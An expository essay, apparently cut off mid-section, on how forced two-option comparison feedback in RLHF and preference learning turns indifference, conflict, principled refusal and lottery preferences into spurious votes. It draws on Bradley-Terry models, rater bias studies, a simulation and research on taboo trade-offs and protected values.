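# When raters would refuse to choose: abstention and indifference in comparison feedback

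## Comparison feedback and the reasons a rater may not want to choose

In comparison feedback, people see two options at a time and say which is better, and their answers are used to train an AI system or to rank several. It is the main input to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that turned raw language models into assistants such as ChatGPT. Researchers also use it to learn how people want an automated rule to allocate scarce goods, such as kidneys for transplant. The question is usually a forced choice, meaning the rater can answer only "A" or "B".

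Some comparisons make choosing hard. In an interview study on kidney allocation, quoted by Flanigan and Si (2026) in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, participants had to imagine one kidney and two patients. Patient A would live ten more years and has one dependent, while Patient B would live twenty more years and has none. One participant reasoned that if the dependent is a child, those ten years determine whether the patient leaves behind a child or someone nearly grown, and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A sensible person might well decline to choose. If she has only two buttons and presses A, the dataset records the case, the chosen patient (A) and the rejected patient (B), just as it would for a rater who had no doubts.

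Flanigan and Si reviewed all 20 interview transcripts from that study. In each interview, the participant talked through three comparisons aloud. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 transcripts, and in 8 of those the signs appeared on at least two comparisons. The signs they looked for include hedging and back-and-forth reasoning, which people also show on the way to a firm answer, so fewer than 18 participants would probably have declined to choose.

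### From a vote to a trained system

A rater votes between two options. For a language model, these are usually two responses to the same prompt, both sampled from the model that the developers want to improve. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic project in which crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies, or the more harmful one if they were trying to provoke bad behaviour. They answered on an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", which had no midpoint. The developers then reduced each graded answer to A or B for training, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that almost everyone in the field trains on comparisons in this reduced form.

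The votes pile up in a dataset. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the usual record as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, with the warning that these are judgments made under time pressure and ambiguity and not ground truth. The next step turns the records into scores, most often with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option gets a score $s$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

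$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_A - s_B))}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so A should win about 73 votes in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. Equal scores give 50 in 100. To fit the scores, the computer searches for the ones that make the recorded votes most probable.

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns such a score. Its training adjusts the network until chosen responses tend to score above rejected ones. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses no separate network. Instead, the score of a response is a constant times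 the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability under the language model and its probability when training began. Each record pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, most strongly when the model still scores the rejected response higher.

Ranking works in much the same way, but with whole systems instead of single responses. Bai and colleagues used their crowdworkers' votes to give their own models Elo scores, which are also used in chess. Some versions of Bradley-Terry allow ties as a third outcome, but the standard record has only a winner and a loser, so a rater who wanted neither response cannot record that.

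### Four kinds of non-choice

Suppose the form did have a third button and the rater pressed it. She could have had quite different reasons.

A rater may be indifferent because she finds the options equally good or sees nothing at stake between them. Flanigan and Si give the example of a runaway trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Indifference is also common in everyday comparison feedback. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen where he could vote between two answers with almost the same content.

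The rater may also be in conflict, with strong reasons on both sides that she cannot resolve. The kidney case is an example, as is a trolley case with her mother on one track and a thousand strangers on the other.

Indifference and conflict can both leave a rater near the midpoint. Flanigan and Si distinguish them by adding up the reasons for A and the reasons for B separately. If the sum of the two totals falls below a threshold, the rater has little reason to choose either side and is indifferent. If the sum is large but the difference between the totals is small relative to it, she is in conflict. Suppose the reasons come to 0.05 on one side and nothing on the other in the sandwich case, and to 0.45 and 0.40 in the case of the mother and the strangers. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, but the sums are 0.05 and 0.85. Bradley-Terry keeps only a difference. Flanigan and Si prove that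 it is the special case of their model in which both thresholds are zero and a rater can judge each case without regard to any other. Hesitation in that special case is just random noise around a definite preference.

A rater may also refuse on principle, because she thinks the options should not be ranked, or not on the feature that separates them. Suppose two patients who need a kidney have identical medical prospects and differ only in sex. A rater who believes sex should not decide who gets the kidney has no other basis for choosing, so she may refuse without feeling torn. The Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, presented the public with pairs of this sort.

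Sometimes a rater's principle applies to a whole series of decisions rather than a single one. Flanigan and Si give the example of a person who mostly wants to divide a good evenly between two recipients but slightly favours her own family, with weights of 90 and 10 per cent. An egalitarian needs to know who got the last item to decide who should get the next, and a question about a single item leaves that out. Her answers therefore reflect only her family loyalty. A standard learner infers a rule that gives everything to the relative, and more comparisons of the same kind would not change this. By her own weights, that rule falls 0.85 short of the best available, compared with 0.90 for the worst possible rule.

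The last kind is a lottery preference, where the rater would rather have chance decide than pick either option. For example, if two patients have equal claims on one kidney, a rater might think fairness calls for drawing lots because a draw gives each of them a chance. This is easy to confuse with indifference, but an indifferent rater would accept giving the kidney to a particular patient as readily as tossing a coin, while a rater who wants a lottery would object to giving it to either patient without one.

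### Ignorance, carelessness and disagreement

A rater can also hesitate when one option is clearly better by her own standards. For example, she may see no difference between two explanations of a drug dose when one contains an error that only a pharmacist would catch, but she will choose at once if somebody points it out. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls such comparisons "hard because hidden", as opposed to "hard because close". In Xing's model, the log-odds of a vote for A (the score gap in Bradley-Terry terms) equal the true difference in value multiplied by the rater's attention, plus a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the more familiar format. If the default is zero, a true difference of 4 with attention of 0.05 gives log-odds of 0.2, and so does a true difference of 0.2 with attention of 1. In both cases about 55 raters in 100 vote for A, and the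 fitted gap is the same small number. Xing proves that collecting more votes does not solve this problem, because value cannot be separated from attention and habit using votes alone.

Lack of effort has a similar effect on the numbers. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, count sloppiness, misread instructions and faulty interfaces as annotation error, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce. They want to preserve real differences of judgment. Telling the two apart afterwards is difficult, and they report that even raters' written reasons do not fully settle it.

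Disagreement occurs between raters, each of whom can have a genuine preference. In one public dataset, a user asks for five recipes for blue cocktails. One response goes straight to the recipes and the other opens with a friendly introduction. One annotator prefers the first and another prefers the second. Had both chosen "tie", Xu and colleagues would call it shared indifference, which they distinguish from disagreement. That reading of a tie seems too narrow, because a tie records only that neither response won, and a conflicted rater can also choose it. Xu and colleagues themselves add that some options are incomparable.

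Votes alone cannot distinguish indifference from disagreement. A 50-50 result can come from a hundred raters who do not care, or from fifty who firmly want A and fifty who firmly want B, and the Bradley-Terry model scores A and B equally in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a proof that two-option votes cannot reveal which types of rater make up a crowd. Researchers need rankings of three or more responses to learn that.

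### Why the kinds matter

A rater's reason for not choosing matters because the system should behave differently in each case. If raters are indifferent, it can do whatever is easiest, and nobody loses. If they are torn, any fixed default overrides something they care about, so it is usually better to lay out both sides or leave the decision to a person. If they refuse on principle, that is a reason to keep the feature out of the system's decisions altogether. If they want a lottery, the system should randomise. If they lack knowledge, somebody should give them the facts and ask again.

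Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, gives an example of how forcing a choice can do harm. A community must choose between planting trees and building a playground. Anna wants the trees; Basel and Cora are indifferent. If each may name only one project, Basel and Cora might both happen to name the playground. It then wins by two votes to one, although nobody prefers it and Anna is worse off. If they may name both, the trees win. If Basel and Cora were undecided instead of indifferent, Gerasimou suggests it could be better to delay the decision and inform them first.

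### The small-improvement test

Economists discuss this boundary using the term "incomplete preferences". A person has complete preferences if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. Her preferences are incomplete if she cannot compare some pair of options, and so neither prefers one nor is indifferent. When preferences are complete, choices are a fairly direct guide to what a person wants. Danan, in *Dissertation Abstract*, a summary of a doctoral thesis on indecisiveness, points out that this inference is harder when preferences are incomplete, since someone who cannot compare two options may still have to take one.

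One way to expose the difference is to improve one option slightly and ask again. Andersson and Hsieh (2025) explain the reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, using an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. It does not seem to be, so the original careers were not equally good. Before Raz, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

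We can apply the test to raters by slightly improving one option. If we put a coin in the wrapper of the old sandwich, an indifferent person will now spare that sandwich. If patient A gets ten years and one month instead of ten years, the participant who expected to lose sleep will probably still lose sleep.

Philosophers dispute what the argument proves about value. Some think the careers do have a ranking, but we don't know it. John Broome and others attribute the problem to vagueness, since it may be indeterminate which career is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. Ruth Chang holds that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument works only if we already have a reason to trust transitivity (if X beats Y and Y is at least as good as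 Z, then X beats Z) more than completeness. Someone who trusts completeness more can reverse the argument and conclude that transitivity fails.

Comparison feedback can leave most of this open, because the rater's state of mind matters there, not the true worth of the careers. The worry about ignorance still applies, though. A rater who cannot tell which drug dose is right will not switch for slightly nicer prose either, so a failure to switch counts against indifference but does not establish conflict. The test can also make a rater who refuses on principle look indifferent. If one of the two patients who differ only in sex were given an extra year of life, she may well choose that patient, even though she still objects to choosing by sex.

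If each option has a single score and A and B score equally, any improvement that raises A's score puts A ahead of B. Single scores therefore cannot represent a person who still has no preference after A improves. Richer choice data can capture this. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed in theory that people's choices may reveal whether they are indifferent or indecisive. Gerasimou tested this in a laboratory with 273 people and 50 menus of £10 gift cards. Participants could pick several cards from a menu, and some could also avoid choosing by paying a small cost. Complete preferences gave the best match for 34 per cent of participants and incomplete preferences for 22 per cent; the rest fitted none of the models well. For nearly two thirds of the incomplete group, the data distinguished indifference from indecisiveness. Choosing between gift cards is a milder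 test than making choices about kidneys. The method also depended on letting people pick more than one card or, in some cases, none, whereas a form with two buttons lets them pick only one.

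## How a forced answer becomes a false preference

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses, A and B. Twenty prefer A and ten prefer B. The other seventy are in a state of non-choice, meaning that they would pick neither if they were free to. The form has only two buttons, so they press one anyway. Call the share of these seventy who press A the tie-breaking lean. Then:

$$\text{forced share for A} = \text{share who prefer A} + (\text{share in non-choice} \times \text{tie-breaking lean})$$

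If the seventy toss fair coins, the lean is 0.5. A gets 20 + 35 = 55 votes and B gets 45. For a single pair, the Bradley-Terry score gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of votes, here ln(55/45), or 0.20. Suppose instead that B is longer and all seventy pick it for that reason. The lean is 0, the vote is 20 to 80 and the gap is −1.39. B gets the higher score even though twice as many raters prefer A as prefer B. If the developers had dropped the seventy, the vote would have been 20 to 10 and the gap 0.69.

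The habit does not have to be universal to reverse the result. If we write $a$ and $b$ for the shares who prefer A and B, $n$ for the share in non-choice and $t$ for the lean, A's lead in the votes is

$$(a - b) + n(2t - 1)$$

The first part is A's real lead, which is 10 points here. The second part is zero when the lean is one half, so raters who choose as if by tossing a fair coin don't change which option is ahead on average. In the example, the vote is tied when 30 of the 70 raters in non-choice (43 per cent) pick A. That is enough to hide a two-to-one preference for A, and B wins if fewer than 30 pick A. The more raters are in non-choice, the smaller the bias towards B needed to hide that preference.

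The votes of the seventy are spurious preferences, which appear in the data only because the raters had to choose. Even if the developers learned that seventy raters had no preference, they could not infer from a result of 55 to 45 what the other thirty wanted. Perhaps nobody preferred A and 55 of the seventy happened to pick it, or perhaps all thirty preferred A and only 25 of the seventy also picked it.

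### The same problem in perception research

Psychologists who study perception often present people with two stimuli and ask them to say which is brighter or louder, guessing if they can't tell. In *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) write the share of "first" answers as the share of real "first" judgments plus the undecided share times a guessing bias, with extra terms for people who press the wrong key. Without those extra terms, this is the formula above. They do not assume that the guessing bias is one half.

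They also show that two different explanations fit forced answers almost equally well. In one, observers are never undecided but draw the line between "first" and "second" off centre. In the other, they are often undecided and guess with a bias. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana simulated 2,000 sets of observers, with the same number of trials for each answer format. Estimates were more accurate when observers could report that they were undecided. With forced answers, the estimates of where indecision began and ended were very poor.

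Some evidence from perception goes against a separate undecided state. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fits models with and without such a state to 19 datasets that show a clear decision bias. After a penalty for extra parameters, the model without an undecided state does better on all but one. So when people judge a faint tilt, their hesitation may be little more than noise around a dividing line, as Bradley-Terry assumes. I would not extend this to a choice between two patients, where people say outright that they are torn.

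### Noise and bias

When raters without a preference choose at random, it is harder to tell which response is ahead. With 100 raters and a 55-45 vote for A, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 10 points either way, so A's lead could easily be chance. Developers would need about 380 raters to establish the lead at that level, but only about 110 if raters without a preference could say so. A large enough dataset does get the order right, even with the random choices.

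More data does not undo the shrinkage of the score gap, however. With a million raters in the same proportions, the gap would still settle at 0.20 rather than 0.69. That may be a fair summary of a crowd in which most people do not care, but it becomes misleading when we compare pairs. Suppose that for another pair, 60 raters prefer A, 30 prefer B and 10 toss coins. The raters with a view are again split two to one, but the gap is now 0.62. A reward model would have to treat the second difference as about three times the size of the first, even though only the number of raters with a view changed.

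A systematic lean is worse. If all the undecided raters pick the longer response, A's share is 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 points for 100 raters and 0.8 points for 10,000. The extra data narrows the margin around the wrong answer. The error can also spread to other responses, because a reward model scores responses it has never seen by what they have in common with earlier winners and losers. If undecided raters pick the longer response in thousands of pairs, the model gives longer responses higher scores, even where raters would have clearly preferred a shorter one.

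The effect of a habit depends on whether it follows a response's position on the screen or a property of the response itself. Suppose undecided raters pick the response on the right 80 per cent of the time. If the developers place response A on the right in a random half of the comparisons, undecided raters will pick it 50 per cent of the time (half of 80 per cent plus half of 20 per cent), so the habit does no more harm than flipping a coin would. Randomising position doesn't correct a habit of picking the longer response, because a response is the same length on either side.

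### What people fall back on

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* gives some idea of how often a form with only two options would make raters pick a winner when they see none. In this 2026 study, human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. The analysis uses judgments from five of the annotators. In 63 per cent of the cases where two annotators disagreed about a pair, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether either answer was better, and a form without a tie option would have turned each of those ties into a vote for one answer.

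People can also report preferences between things that do not differ. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. In the tests with potato chips, the answer sheet included a "no preference" option, but only about 30 per cent chose it. Moving the option up or down the sheet made no significant difference. Offering two or three versions of "no preference" raised the figure to as much as 60 per cent, which suggests that the answer sheet produced many of the reported preferences. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, call it well established that a sizable share of people report preferences between identical samples. Adding a third button therefore will not remove every spurious preference, and a few of the twenty who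 "prefer A" in the example may have no real preference.

People respond to position, among other things. *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* describes a mock consumer survey in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one, and nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason. Asking raters to explain their votes would not have exposed this habit. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments.

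A forced answer can also depend on earlier answers. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* describes a task in which observers performed near chance, so most of their answers should have been guesses. They repeated the same answer in longer runs than independent guesses would produce. Other observers tended to avoid the answer that had just been correct. These habits make guesses non-random but, like position bias, need not favour A or B if the comparisons are in random order.

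The clearest evidence that the options themselves can bias a forced choice comes from experiments in which people first make two options equally attractive. In *Consistency of choice between equally valued alternatives*, each option had two features, one more important than the other. Participants adjusted the pairs until an advantage on the more important feature exactly offset a disadvantage on the other. Later they had to choose between the options they had matched. If they were indifferent and chose at random, they should have picked each option about half the time. Instead, most participants consistently chose the one that was better on the more important feature. The proposed explanation is that people choose in a way they can easily justify to themselves and others.

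Psychologists call this the prominence effect. *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting* (Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2022) tested it with medical treatments that differed in health risk and cost. Participants had already expressed indifference between the options. When they then had to choose, members of the public chose the treatment with the lower health risk in 92 per cent of choices, and experts in 84 per cent. If the seventy undecided raters in the example chose B as often as the public chose the lower health risk, A would get about 26 votes and B about 74.

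These choices may be the real preferences, and the earlier equating may have been the mistake. People may underrate health when they fill in a number and return to their priorities when they choose. This is hard to dismiss because *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* shows that people's answers depend on the kind of question in general. They favour the more important feature more when they choose or say how strongly they prefer something than when they match options or put a price on them. Ratings fall in between. I don't think the experiments settle which answer deserves more trust, but they show that a choice can hide a trade-off the same person would accept under another question. A dataset of forced choices records only the choice. A graded scale such as the one Bai and colleagues used may not help much, since raters also use it to report how strongly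 they prefer one side.

In *What Catches the Eye?*, Das, Pelia and colleagues (2026) had 65 participants choose between infographics about unemployment. The type of comparison in the graphic, such as a percentage scale or a national average, accounted for 58.5 per cent of the variation in preference, and colour for 12.3 per cent. Das and colleagues warn that forced choice probably inflated the first figure, because people may decide by the most visible difference and ignore the rest. They did not run a version with ratings to check.

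For text, length is an obvious possible tie-breaker, but the evidence that undecided raters use it is less direct. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), about 66 per cent of the human annotators' advantage over chance in picking the better output is associated with length. The better outputs also tended to be longer, so part of this association may reflect good judgment. By contrast, in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators comparing mathematical proofs sometimes agreed on a verdict that the word counts would not have predicted. When two proofs were similar in some respect, both annotators often recorded a tie. Because they had that option, they did not need a tie-breaker.

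Sometimes the instructions supply a tiebreaker. The annotation guide in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) tells annotators to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses are otherwise tied, and it also lets them answer "Tie". On a form without that answer, raters following the same instruction would decide every otherwise even comparison by those features. The seventy raters who all choose the longer response are an extreme case, but a milder lean in that direction seems likely.

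### A simulation of forced answers

Flanigan and Si simulated how such habits affect a system that learns from one person's choices. Each decision involves five candidates, such as patients waiting for a kidney, and each candidate has five features with random values between 0 and 1. The simulated person gives each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a candidate's true score is the weighted sum of the features. They repeated the simulation with 40 random sets of weights, most of which put much of the weight on one or two features.

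The person compares two candidates at a time. The thresholds for indifference and conflict are both 0.25. When she is neither indifferent nor conflicted, her votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a candidate with an advantage of 0.1 wins about 73 votes in 100.

When she is indifferent or in conflict, she still has to answer. In the benchmark, she votes as Bradley-Terry predicts even then. Flanigan and Si compared this with three other ways of answering:

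- She tosses a fair coin.
- She goes by her top priority, picking whichever candidate does better on the feature she weights most, and turns to the next feature only if they are exactly level.
- She picks the candidate more similar to herself. Her own five features are random too.

The learning algorithm fits a Bradley-Terry model in every case. It selects informative questions and stops when its estimate of the weights has settled, so the errors are not simply due to too few questions.

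In the benchmark, the learned weights were almost exactly right. With the other three ways of answering, the errors were 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, and they followed the expected pattern. When the person fell back on her top priority, the learned weight on that feature was too high in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. When she favoured people like herself, the weights shifted towards her own features in 35 of 40 runs. Coin tosses did not shift the weights in either direction.

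Even a fair coin causes errors. Suppose one feature has all the weight and two candidates differ on it by 0.2. That is below the threshold for indifference, so the person tosses a coin and the better candidate wins half the time. With the settings in this simulation, Bradley-Terry predicts that the better candidate will win 88 times in 100. The algorithm treats the noise level as known, so it can fit the worse candidate's extra wins only by changing the weights.

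Flanigan and Si then measured how much worse the resulting decisions were, judged by the true weights. The average loss is a share of the typical difference between the best and worst candidates, estimated from 300 random decisions. The worst-case loss is the largest loss the learned weights could cause in any decision, as a share of the largest possible difference.

| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
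|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Similarity to herself | 2.6% | 39% |

A smaller example shows how both columns can be true. Suppose two features have true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the algorithm learns 0.8 and 0.2. Candidate A has 0 on the first feature and 1 on the second. Candidate B has 0.26 on the first and 0 on the second. A is far better by the true weights, with 0.4 against about 0.16, but B wins narrowly by the learned weights, with 0.208 against 0.2. Choosing B loses about 0.24 in true value, but a mistake this large requires a candidate with a very high score on the underrated feature and a very low score on the other. If we draw pairs of candidates at random, the two sets of weights disagree on only about one pair in nine, mostly when the candidates are close, and the average loss over all pairs is less than 0.01.

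This also explains why tossing a coin does better than the top-priority habit on average but worse in the worst case. A person who leans on her top priority exaggerates something she does care about, which limits the damage of even a bad mistake. Errors from coin tosses aren't tied to what she cares about, so they can matter more in the worst possible decision. Favouring people like oneself can pull the weights towards features the person barely cares about, and it does worst both on average and in the worst case.

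Which column matters depends on where the system will be used. The average is reassuring if the cases resemble the random ones and small losses can offset each other. It is less reassuring for kidneys, where a rare bad decision falls on a particular patient. Real patients are not uniformly random, since age and life expectancy are related, for example, but nobody selects them to expose the system's worst mistake. Language models' responses are even less like a random sample because training steers the models towards responses that score highly, so the average loss could understate the problem.

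The simulation favors forced choice in some ways. Whenever the person has a definite preference, her votes fit the model perfectly, and the algorithm knows in advance which features matter to her. Other assumptions could make the damage look larger or smaller than it would be in practice. The thresholds of 0.25 are meant to make indecision common but not dominant, and are not estimates of how often real people hesitate. Each simulated person also always breaks ties the same way, whereas a real rater might toss a coin over trivial cases and fall back on her top priority in hard ones. The evidence on the prominence effect makes the top-priority habit plausible, but the preference for people like oneself is more of a guess. The simulation also leaves out people who refuse to choose on principle or who want a lottery.

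Finally, the simulation models one rater at a time, while most comparison feedback comes from many. In a pooled dataset, the lean in the formula is an average over everyone in non-choice. If raters favour people like themselves but differ a great deal from one another, their leans may largely cancel out. The leans probably won't cancel if most raters are young graduates, and hiring more young graduates would make the result look more certain without removing the lean.

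## Trade-offs people refuse to make

Real people object to some comparisons, whereas the person in Flanigan and Si's simulation only hesitates over them. If a stranger asked a mother what she would charge for her child, the question would offend her rather than leave her wavering between two figures. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, define a taboo trade-off as a comparison or transaction that violates deeply held intuitions about certain relationships and the values that go with them.

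### Why a comparison can offend

Some comparisons are hard without being offensive, such as ranking a career as a lawyer against one as a clarinettist. When a comparison does offend, Fiske and Tetlock trace the offence to "constitutive incommensurability", an idea they take from Joseph Raz and others. Two values are incommensurable in this sense when weighing one against the other undermines it, or as they put it, when "to compare is to destroy". For example, part of being someone's friend is refusing to put a price on the friendship, so a person who names a price is already less of a friend.

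Their theory sorts relationships into four models, each with its own way of comparing things. In communal sharing, as in a close family, people distinguish members from outsiders and keep no accounts. Authority ranking, as in an army, puts people in order. Equality matching, as in a car pool, lets people add and subtract turns. Only market pricing uses ratios, which let people compare unlike things in a common currency. People take offence when somebody uses the rules of one model to value something that belongs to another. For example, a newcomer to a five-person car pool might offer to drive every eighth day instead of every fifth because she owns a Mercedes. Car buyers routinely weigh comfort against cost, but she is applying market pricing to an arrangement based on equal turns. People usually react most strongly when someone brings prices into communal sharing, as a mother would if she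 billed her sick child $30 an hour for nursing.

A forced choice assumes that the options have an order, and Bradley-Terry scores also assume that the distances between them are meaningful. If the theory is right, communal sharing provides neither an order nor meaningful distances. Cultures also differ in which model they apply to a given situation, so raters from different places may reject different comparisons. In rural Burkina Faso, for example, neighbours will help build a house in return for food or beer, but an offer of wages would insult them. The 1997 paper supports its theory mainly with examples and pilot data, and the experiments came three years later.

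### The hospital administrator

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, began by asking students from campus political groups about buying ordinary things, such as food and house cleaning, and about buying votes, body parts and adoption rights. On an index built from seven-point scales, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the second group. Libertarians showed little outrage at either kind, so not all the students shared the taboo.

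The second experiment compared taboo trade-offs with tragic ones, which set one sacred value against another, such as a life against a life. Each of 228 participants read one version of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In the taboo version, Robert can pay $1,000,000 for a liver transplant that will save Johnny, who is five, or spend the money on things like better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the tragic version, there is one liver, and both Johnny and an equally sick boy of six need it. The story ends with Robert's choice, which he either finds easy and makes quickly, or finds very difficult and makes only after long thought. Participants then rated the decision and their feelings about it, which gave an outrage score from 1 to 7.

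| Trade-off | Easy, quick decision | Difficult, slow decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo (a life or $1,000,000) | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Tragic (a life or a life) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought worse of Robert for deliberating at length when he was weighing a child against money (the taboo version), but better of him when he was weighing two children (the tragic version). In the taboo version, outrage was lowest (1.51) when he saved Johnny at once and highest (5.71) when he deliberated and then chose the hospital. It was still about 3.4 when he deliberated and then saved Johnny. In the tragic version, which boy he saved hardly affected how people judged him.

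The stories always paired slowness with difficulty, so the participants may have objected to Robert's doubt rather than the time he took. They were also judging someone else's decision instead of making one. Even so, the result suggests that response time is a poor way to find the raters who struggle. A rater who thinks a comparison is shameful has a reason to answer at once, and her quick vote would look like an easy one. In the tragic cases, people accept that somebody must decide who gets the liver, but they expect that person to agonise, and a rater working through a queue of kidney patients has little chance to. Fiske and Tetlock add, using the mother in *Sophie's Choice* as their example, that having to choose between two children can be worse than the loss itself. That may be one reason some people would rather toss a coin.

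How a trade-off is described can change which of the two kinds it seems to be. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert's choice would look tragic, for example, if the new equipment were going to save other children. The wording of the two options on a form therefore has some influence on whether raters object to the pair.

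### Protected values

Decision researchers study the same resistance under another name. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, use the term for values that people will not trade off against others, especially economic ones. They propose that such values come from absolute rules about actions rather than from concern about consequences. People with a protected value for forests, for instance, say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. Baron and Spranca expected several other tendencies to follow, and found them in five studies. People with protected values tend to:

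- treat a small violation as no better than a large one;
- feel bound by the rule themselves, whatever others do;
- see the rule as a moral obligation;
- get angry at the thought of a trade-off;
- deny that the trade-off is ever necessary.

Researchers measure protected values by describing an act and asking whether it would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, or unacceptable no matter how great they were. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 acts, and 57 per cent of the responses were the second answer. The share was 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a local river and 28 per cent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins. Taken literally, the second answer about the river means that a company should not dump even one load of trash there to cure malaria. Baron and Leshner suspected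 that people had not thought of such cases.

In one of their experiments, 63 people answered questions about eight acts twice. Between rounds, two of the four groups tried to think of benefits that would justify half of the acts. The share of absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent for those acts and stayed about the same for the rest, at 46 and then 47 per cent.

People abandoned some of their refusals after a little thought, but kept most of them. Of the written replies tallied, 51 concerned acts that the person had first ruled out absolutely. People kept to that answer in 34 of these, including 16 in which they had just described a case where the act would be acceptable. Most of the exceptions exchanged like for like, such as species for species. Baron and Leshner rightly count these as trade-offs, but someone who would sacrifice two species to save twenty has not agreed to sell one.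 She has accepted what Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off and may still reject a taboo one. The earlier questions in the experiment were about like-for-like exchanges, so they may also have suggested the exceptions.

An absolute refusal is harder to maintain when the harm is unlikely. If no benefit can justify losing a species, then no benefit should justify a policy that risks it, because a 10 per cent risk, taken repeatedly, leads to a loss about one time in ten. In another experiment, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat whose possible harms ranged from stomach aches to extinctions. For a given harm, some people said they would accept the wheat only if it caused none of that harm, or would not accept it even then. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they still approved the wheat in 43 per cent of these cases, compared with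 7.5 per cent when the chance was 1 in 10. Where people had not taken an absolute position, they approved it in 86 and 34 per cent of cases, respectively.

Baron and Leshner considered that people might treat 1 in 10 million as zero, in which case approving the wheat would not contradict their rule. So in a further experiment, with ten other issues, they varied the amount of harm as well as its probability. People with protected values were less willing to allow an act as the number of violations rose from 1 to 125. This is hard to explain by rounding alone and conflicts with the claim that the amount of harm does not matter. Baron and Leshner summarize protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held".

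Protected values can also clash with each other. In a budget exercise, participants imagined being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes. When they held protected values for both programmes, they prioritised one in 53 per cent of cases, but in 35 per cent they preferred to cut some from each, a compromise they could not express on a form with only two options.

### Firm refusals and opening positions

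Other evidence suggests that some protected values are steadier than this. Many people change their answer when a question describes the same outcomes in different words. Tanner and Medin (2004), in another paper called *Protected Values*, found this effect among people with few protected values but not among those with strong ones. Lim and Baron found protected values in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, and reported that neither posturing nor mere strength of feeling seemed to explain them.

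These findings are compatible with those of Baron and Leshner, since a person can hold the same view however the question is worded and still not have considered every exception. Some refusals are firm and others are open to change, but the first answer looks the same in both cases. A follow-up question can help to separate them, for example by asking for an exception or describing a smaller risk, but it can also put pressure on people. Someone who is told to look for exceptions and then asked the same question again may guess which answer the researcher hopes for. In the experiment with eight acts, the other answers did not change, but this does not rule out such guessing, because the request for exceptions concerned particular acts.

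*What's bad is easy*, a paper on taboo values, raises the question of whether people who refuse to answer are exercising a right or whether a badly phrased question has shut them out. In the first case the refusal should stand, and in the second the question needs rewriting. Survey researchers who ask what a forest is worth in dollars sometimes call refusals "protest responses" and, as Baron and Leshner describe, try to overcome them by asking only whether the person would accept a certain amount, yes or no. They use the two-answer format to get around an objection that a dataset of comparisons would need to record.

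### Trading patients against patients

Health economists meet such objections when they ask how many patients of one kind are worth a given number of another. Some of them favour this question, called the person trade-off, for setting priorities in health care. Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, compared it with the time trade-off, which asks how many years in good health would be as good as, say, 50 years with paraplegia. If the answer is 40, a year with paraplegia counts as 0.8 of a healthy year. Saving 125 people with paraplegia should then be as good as saving 100 people without it.

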